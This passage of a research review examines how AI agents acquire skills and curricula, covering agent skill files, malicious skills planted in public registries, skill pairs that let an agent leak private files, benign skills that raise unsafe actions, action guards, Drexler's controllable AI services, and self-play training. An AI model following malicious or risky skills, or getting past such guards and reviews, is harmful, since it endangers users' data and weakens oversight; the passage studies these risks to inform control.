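The self-written skills did worse than no skills at all, partly for reasons that have little to do with their quality. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened them. Sometimes the agent did follow a self-written skill, but the skill was bad. In a task that involved measuring vital signs by radar, the self-written skill left out a cross-check that the human-written one included, and its limits were too loose to flag an implausible result. A specialist could have spotted both faults by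 reading the file, whereas they would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

Other results suggest that the problem is writing skills without testing them. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points on average, though the tasks and models were different. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* describes a program that repeatedly edits a skill and keeps only the changes that pass a validation step. The resulting skills did at least as well as human-written ones in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and way of running the model that Microsoft tested.

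Even good instructions can make an agent perform worse. Success fell on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks when agents had human-written skills, in some cases because the skill replaced a better method the model would otherwise have used. GoodAI had warned that taught habits could cause the same problem. Shorter instructions helped more than long ones, and they also give inspectors less to read. The five tasks with the longest instructions improved by only 0.7 points on average, while those with short or medium-length ones improved by about 20.

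Deleting a skill's folder gives people only limited control, because the model may still be able to do the task without it. Without any skills, the agents still succeeded about two-thirds as often as with them (33.9/50.5). Someone who removes a skill for a dangerous task would have to test whether the model can still do the task.

### The model chooses

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested how well agents perform when they have to find the right skills themselves, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 real skills. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 55.4 per cent of the time when told to load the skills written for each task. Its success rate fell to 51.2 per cent when it could choose which of those skills to load, and to 43.5 per cent when irrelevant skills were added. When it had to search the whole collection, with the skills written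 for the tasks removed, it scored 38.4 per cent, only three points better than with no skills. Two other models did slightly worse in that setting than with no skills.

Someone who had read every skill would often have been wrong about which ones Claude would use, because it loaded all the relevant skills in only 49 per cent of runs when it had a free choice, and in 31 per cent when irrelevant skills were also available. Newer models may choose better, since Li and colleagues found that finding the skills was usually not what held agents back. But they also found that agents often failed after opening the right skill, so knowing which skills an agent has opened isn't enough to predict what it will do.

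Developers could load the skills for each job themselves, as Liu and colleagues did in their first test. That worked best for Claude, but someone has to know in advance which skills each job needs.

### Harmless skills and harmful actions

A skill that looks harmless on inspection can still make an agent more dangerous. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models skills that contained only legitimate procedures, then tested them on ordinary and harmful requests. Success on the ordinary requests rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, but the share of harmful requests on which an agent took at least one unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone. With general instructions for household tasks, it recognised the danger but still put the phone in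 the microwave and turned it on.

Skills written by experts had much the same effect. Skills that the agents improved using feedback from ordinary tasks did too, and the agents acted unsafely more often as those skills got better. The content of the instructions seems to matter, because relevant skills led to unsafe actions in 53.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent for randomly chosen skills and 39.1 per cent for unrelated text of the same length. Checking a skill's instructions won't show how the agent will use them, since a manual for posting on a website works equally well for an advertisement and a fraud.

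Zhang and colleagues had more success checking actions. A guard that examined each proposed action before the agent could carry it out lowered the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 points on the three benchmarks. The agents kept some of their gains on ordinary tasks. The guard doesn't need information about which skill the agent is using, so it would also work for a system whose skills are mixed in one network.

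Pairs of skills can create risks that neither has alone. If one skill can read private files and another can send data over the internet, an agent with both can leak the files. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for such combinations in a public registry called ClawHub. The 651 skills that were safe by their rules make 211,575 pairs, and a scanner flagged 22 per cent of them. Based on human review of a sample, the team estimated that only about 18 per cent of the flagged risks were real. That would still leave thousands of risky pairs that checking one skill at a time would miss.

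Whether a risky pair of skills leads to harmful action then depends on the model. One Claude model always began to carry out a harmful request, while another refused the same request with the same pairs of skills. When Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and varied the installed skills, the model they tested complied most often with no skills installed. Removing a risky pair can block one way of causing harm, but it doesn't make a compliant model refuse harmful requests.

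### Faulty and malicious entries

Anyone can publish an Agent Skill, and estimates of how many are dangerous vary widely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 skills and found at least one security weakness in 26.1 per cent, a count that includes careless mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. One marketplace's own scanners flagged 46.8 per cent. But *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects they came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This method could miss an attacker who builds a convincing project around a malicious skill.

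Some attacks are real. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a search of about 150,000 skills that flagged 620. Reviewers confirmed that 400 of them were malicious. Many of these were in registries that already ran security checks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub.

When attacks are rare, a scanner can raise many alarms even though few of them turn out to be real attacks. Suppose 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 526 alarms, but only 27 will be real. Reviewers can read 526 short documents, but they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

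Agents can't be relied on to catch what the reviewers miss. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) reports that in tests, an agent using GPT-5.4 followed risky skills without noticing the danger 17 per cent of the time, and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 49 per cent of the time. A skill can also change after someone has checked it. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in abandoned online projects that an attacker could take over. Keeping a private copy of each approved skill would prevent this, but the copy would miss later corrections.

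### A library that can work without a language model

*Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) combines a library of readable skills with a gradual curriculum. The system stores each skill as a "method", a rule for splitting a task into smaller ones. For example, a method can split sending a package to another city into taking it to the airport by truck, flying it, and delivering it by truck. An ordinary planning program applies these rules until only basic actions remain, such as loading a truck.

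The system builds its curriculum in four steps:

1. A language model solves a tiny problem and marks which actions complete which subtask.
2. A program checks that the plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal.
3. The program turns each subtask into a separate lesson and puts the simplest first.
4. The system works through the lessons and saves the methods it learns.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila compared this automatic curriculum with expert-designed lessons and with no lessons, where the planner had to ask the language model whenever it lacked a method, on four kinds of planning problem. Without lessons, the system failed on the medium and large problems in the two harder kinds. The model's suggestions often looked sensible but led to dead ends, and the planner used up its allowed questions while backtracking. With the automatic curriculum, the system learned most of the methods from tiny problems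 and reused them on much larger ones. In the two easier kinds, however, the lessons used more computation than they saved.

With the expert's lessons, the system never needed the language model during the tests. This comes closest to what GoodAI hoped for, because people could read every method the planner used and trace every action back to a rule. With the automatic curriculum, the language model still filled any gaps, so new methods could appear during use. Xu and Muñoz-Avila did not test whether people could predict or correct the system better.

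The approach also needs an exact description of what each action requires and changes. If the description of loading a truck doesn't mention that some packages are fragile, a plan that breaks them will pass the check. Package delivery is fairly easy to describe this way, but comforting a patient is not.

### General ability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends the idea of separate units to AI as a whole. Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Most discussions of very advanced AI instead imagine a single agent with its own goals. One of Drexler's services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

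People could control each service without understanding how it works inside, by limiting the information and resources it receives and having other services check its work. A translation system might contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, but if it receives only a text and returns only a translation, it has few ways to act on that knowledge. Drexler says these measures reduce the problem of controlling AI but don't solve it.

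A unified system might outcompete such a collection. It doesn't lose information in handovers between services, and it can apply what it learns in one task to the rest. It also avoids handover delays. If a person spends ten minutes checking each of a project's 50 handovers, the checks add more than eight hours. A company whose rivals skip these checks will be tempted to skip them too.

Drexler replies that companies gain little by handing their strategic decisions to AI, and that people can guide and monitor basic research without slowing it down. His argument is more convincing for research than for work such as defending a network, where an attack may be over before anyone has read the first report.

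One possible compromise is a general model that uses many separate skill manuals, as the agents in SkillsBench do. Manuals raised scores by 11.6 points in software engineering, which general training covers well, and by 28.8 points in natural science. Better general training might therefore make manuals less useful. But GPT-5.5, the strongest model without manuals, still gained at least 15.8 points from them, so companies have a reason to keep them for now.

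This compromise keeps the skills separate but gives up the limits that make Drexler's services safer, because the same model reads every manual and can use all the tools. Even truly separate services might begin to act like a single agent if they pass work to one another freely. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding this as a subject for further study.

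## Who should write the curriculum, people or machines?

Someone or something has to decide which skills to teach, however the system stores them. People who write every lesson by hand know what they meant to teach, but they work slowly, and GoodAI's plan might need a million skills. A program can choose or write lessons much faster and adjust them to the learner, but it may teach skills that nobody asked for.

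*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that curricula were long unpopular in AI because well-sorted lessons are hard to find. Interest has grown again since programs began to generate their own lessons by playing against themselves.

### The case against writing lessons by hand

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first but later holds it back. The breakthrough then comes from search or learning, general methods that can use much more computing power. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search rather than human understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and Sutton also sees it in speech recognition and computer vision.

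A hand-written curriculum also contains human knowledge about which skills matter and what order to learn them in. But Sutton's examples are of knowledge built into programs, and a system that learns from lessons can still benefit from more computing power. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against the skills GoodAI planned to program in than against those it planned to teach.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, criticises what he calls the manual path to general AI, in which researchers first discover the necessary building blocks and then put them together. He gives three reasons why the second step may fail:

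- There are too many ways to combine the parts. If 30 parts each came in three versions, there would be 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, combinations.
- Parts interact, so a version that works well with some parts may fail with others.
- When a machine with dozens or hundreds of parts goes wrong, it is hard to find the part at fault, especially if each one is a neural network that nobody fully understands. The most ambitious projects Clune cites had combined about six to thirteen.

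Clune's building blocks are mostly parts of an AI system, such as types of memory, rather than skills like opening a door, but he also doubts that people could write the curriculum. They would have to create a huge number of training environments and understand each AI student well enough to put those environments in the right order. Clune instead proposes an AI-generating algorithm, a program that would search for the network design, the learning method and the training environments all at once. Evolution produced human minds, which shows that such a process can work, but it needed an enormous amount of computation.

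Both arguments are about the fastest way to make capable systems. Even if they are right, a slower method could be worth choosing if it gave people more control. Clune largely accepts this. He writes that people have less control over an AI-generating algorithm than over a machine they build piece by piece, and that the second approach is likely to be safer because the builders understand more of what each part does. However, he adds that neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter. He also finds it hard to imagine people not taking the faster path, and a safer method only helps if developers use it.

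### What GoodAI did next

GoodAI itself moved towards automation. Rosa (2019), in *GoodAI*, announced Badger, a design in which an agent consists of many small modules called experts. All the experts follow the same policy but have separate memories, and the agent adapts to a new task as they exchange messages. An outer training process finds the shared policy by testing generations of agents on many tasks. When a reader compared Badger with older hand-built systems, Rosa replied that GoodAI did not design how the experts coordinate. The prototypes then handled only toy tasks.

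In its research roadmap, GoodAI (2021) argued that any fixed set of lessons eventually runs out, or runs out of lessons at the right difficulty, and it wanted agents that could invent their own goals. It still planned to train agents gradually, on vast curricula that would become increasingly like those for people. GoodAI also distinguished two ways of reusing a skill. Some skills are parts of other skills, which break without them. Others, like reading, are tools for learning, and a person who could no longer read would still know what they had learned from books. Teachers who want to delete a skill need to know which kind it is.

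GoodAI later turned to language models. GoodAI's *Long-Term Memory* describes work on memory systems meant to let language-model agents keep learning from experience. AI People, a game with AI characters, closed to players indefinitely in April 2025. GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025) describes indoor drones that four engineers built in four months. The drones use a language-model agent to interpret instructions such as "search the second floor and find any people" and decide what to do next. GoodAI (2026) reported in June that it had finished a second prototype and was looking for partners to test it.

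In the School for AI, GoodAI had found it very time-consuming to explain tasks to a system that shared almost no language with it. Pretrained language models also reduced this problem, since they understand instructions from the start. GoodAI's change of direction is only weak evidence against hand-written curricula, because the roadmap contains general reasons for it, not the results of a comparison.

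### Choosing lessons by learning progress

An automatic curriculum can leave people to list the lessons and let a program decide which comes next. One way is to choose the lesson on which the learner is improving fastest. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, describe several versions of this idea. The simplest repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a lesson, and the learner practises it.
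2. The program calculates r, the change in the learner's score since it last practised that lesson.
3. It updates its estimate of progress on the lesson, Q, to αr + (1 − α)Q, where α sets how much the latest result counts.
4. It usually picks the lesson with the largest estimate next, ignoring any minus sign, but occasionally picks one at random.

Ignoring the minus sign helps to prevent forgetting, because a falling score attracts attention just as a rising one does. Suppose a robot has three lessons, α is 0.5, and the program has just tried each lesson once:

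| Lesson | Previous score | New score | Change, r | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 90 | 70 | −20 | 2 | −9 |
| Carry a parcel | 30 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Stack a shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the program picks a skill at random 10 per cent of the time, it will choose carrying about 93 per cent of the time. If the robot practises carrying again and improves only from 50 to 52, the estimate for carrying falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 14 = 8. Unlocking now has the largest estimate, 9, so the program goes back to the skill the robot was forgetting.

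Matiisen and colleagues tested such programs on adding long numbers and navigating mazes in Minecraft. The programs beat the best hand-written curriculum when one setting controlled the length of both numbers. When the two lengths could vary separately, the hand-written curriculum was hard to beat, and choosing lessons at random also did well. In Minecraft, an agent that trained only on the hardest maze learned nothing, while the automatic curriculum did about as well as a carefully tuned manual one. People had designed the five steps leading up to that maze, so the program automated only the timing of the lessons.

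The method's main weakness is that its estimate for a task like stacking a shelf is zero, whether the robot is almost ready to learn it or needs months of other lessons first. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) found the same problem in a test of this kind of program. Early on, the agent spent 66 per cent of its training on tasks that were still too hard for it. Later it spent 90 per cent on two tasks it had already learned. The paper's own method avoids this by having people specify which tasks depend on which others.

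### Asking a language model what will help later

A lesson can also be valuable for what it makes possible later, which recent progress on the lesson itself doesn't measure. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, tried to account for this value using a language model's general knowledge. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. Before training began, they had the model judge which goals would help with which others, and which skills would show that the agent was ready for a new goal.

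Leaving out some scaling, the main part of their method gives each goal this priority:

priority = recent progress × (importance + help with other goals)

Suppose people care only about collecting 64 pieces of wood, and the agent's recent progress on collecting 32 pieces is 10. The smaller goal has no importance of its own, so its priority under ordinary learning progress is 10 × 0 = 0. If the language model rates how much the smaller goal helps with the larger one at 0.9, the smaller goal's priority becomes 10 × 0.9 = 9.

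Pappalardo and colleagues tested four target goals, with five runs of each method. These are the average success rates after about 1.5 billion steps in the game:

| Target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished at a similar level, but the language model's judgements made learning faster. Agents that practised only the target had no success on any of the four by the end.

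The comparison put the ordinary method at a disadvantage. Only the target counted, so the method had no basis for preferring one supporting goal to another. A person could have specified that collecting 32 pieces of wood comes before collecting 64, but doing this for every goal would be slow, since 256 goals make 65,280 ordered pairs. As a check, Pappalardo and colleagues also scrambled the goals in the language model's map of which goals help with others, and some of the benefit remained. In the successful dungeon and furnace runs, the scrambled map had still assigned a high value to a real stepping stone, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe.

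The gains were smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. Agents that could use only basic actions learned somewhat faster at first with the language model's judgements, but both methods led to similar final scores. Agents using one method also achieved about 94 per cent of the goals achieved with the other. Agents that could reuse behaviour they had learned for other goals benefited more. Their average success rate was 31.3 per cent with the judgements and 25.5 per cent without them.

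The 94 per cent overlap may be the most useful result for people who want to know what a system will be able to do. It suggests that, at least for the simpler agents, the list of goals influenced the final abilities more than the program's choices among those goals did.

### Choosing lessons by regret

Other programs create the training environments themselves. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), developers leave some features of an environment open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and a program fills them in. The program looks for mazes with high regret, where the agent falls well short of the best possible score, because these are difficult but solvable. If it looked only for mazes where the agent scores badly, it would learn to wall off the goal completely.

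The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use its best result as an estimate. If both agents score 10 in an open room, the estimated regret is zero and the first agent has nothing left to learn there. If the goal is walled off, both score 0 and the regret is again zero. If the second agent's best score in a maze with one gap is 9 and the first agent averages 3, the regret is 6, so the program favours that maze. Once the first agent has learned to find the gap, the program has to build something harder.

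This works only while the second agent outperforms the first. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out that if the second agent stops improving, the first has to learn only enough to match it, and the curriculum stalls. In earlier methods, the program that designs the lessons is also difficult to train, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) calls their "Achilles' heel."

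### Systems that write their own problems

Language models can write new problems as well as choose between existing ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to set programming problems and solve them. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer checks the answers by running the programs, so nobody has to supply them.

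The model also earns a reward for setting a problem. If it solves its own problem on none or all of its attempts, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate. With eight attempts, a problem it solves four times earns 0.5, and one it solves only once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest rewards to problems the model nearly always fails to solve. It doesn't measure whether a problem teaches anything useful, so a problem could earn a high reward just for being obscure.

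The method raised the average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent. The model's combined average for mathematics and coding was 50.4 per cent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The two models started from different versions of Qwen, which may explain some of the gap. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text in pretraining.

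With a Llama model, the method occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment". The self-written lessons may not have caused it, because pretrained models can produce disturbing text without them. But the lessons were all about programs, so someone who had read them all might not have expected such reasoning.

Newer systems select their problems more carefully. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that writes planning problems as short stories and attempts each one eight times. It trains only on the problems it solves at least once but not every time. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) introduces DiagEvo, which records the causes of recurring mistakes and writes new questions about them. The paper also describes a system that applies a form of regret to language models by comparing a model's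 score on a problem with and without a hint.

Careful selection matters because systems that write their own lessons can easily go wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites research that found that a system normally collapses if it doesn't filter its training data or if its reward is no longer reliably tied to reality. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that a model tends to write tidy, familiar problems and neglect rare ones. Without an automatic way to check answers, the model also can't measure how hard its problems are. Machine-written lessons are therefore most reliable in subjects like programming and least reliable in subjects like tact, where people would also struggle to write a curriculum by hand.

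### Sharing the work

People can keep some control over an automatic curriculum by limiting what it may teach, as in all the systems described here. Matiisen and colleagues listed the lessons, Dennis and colleagues decided which features of a maze could change, and Pappalardo and colleagues wrote the 256 goals. Zhao and colleagues allowed three kinds of problem, banned software packages that might damage the computer, and accepted only programs that gave the same output when run twice.

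Clune complains that no amount of practice at Go or virtual football will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. This limitation is useful to someone trying to control what a system learns. But a narrow set of tasks gives less control over a pretrained model working in a flexible medium such as computer code. Zhao and colleagues' model got much better at mathematics without training on any mathematics problems from the tests' subject areas, so its improvement extended beyond the tasks it practised.

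People can also set the order of the problems and let the model train itself. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles about which characters are telling the truth. The model trained without answers from people, first on puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five. Its average accuracy rose from 31.0 to 44.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent when it trained on all the puzzles mixed together. The planned order helped about as much when the model had reliable feedback, so the benefit was not specific to self-training.

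People could also keep a log of what the program taught. Zhao and colleagues' system already stores every valid problem to use as an example when writing new ones. It can propose 192 problems in each training step, or 38,400 in 200 steps. A person reading one a minute would need 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them all. Reading a random sample would reveal the common kinds of lesson but could miss a rare one that mattered. DiagEvo's record of mistakes might be more useful to an inspector, since it gives a reason for each new question. Pappalardo and colleagues used their logs to show how practice moved from small amounts of wood to the target as the agent improved. None of these studies tested whether reading a log helps people predict what the system will do.

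The language model's map in the Craftax study exists before training starts, so people could read it, correct mistaken links and remove goals they didn't want the agent to practise. Pappalardo and colleagues did not try this. Their map included only helpful effects, but an inspector would also want to know which lessons might damage an earlier skill or encourage a bad habit.

Tests before each advance are already common, as in Zeng and colleagues' system, but they check only whether the learner has mastered the current lesson, so a model that had learned to cheat would also pass. None of the automatic systems described here includes the pause that Steunebrink wanted, in which people decide whether to go on. Adding one would be simple, but its value would depend on how often it happened. If people checked Zhao and colleagues' system every 50 steps, it could write up to 9,600 problems between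 checks.
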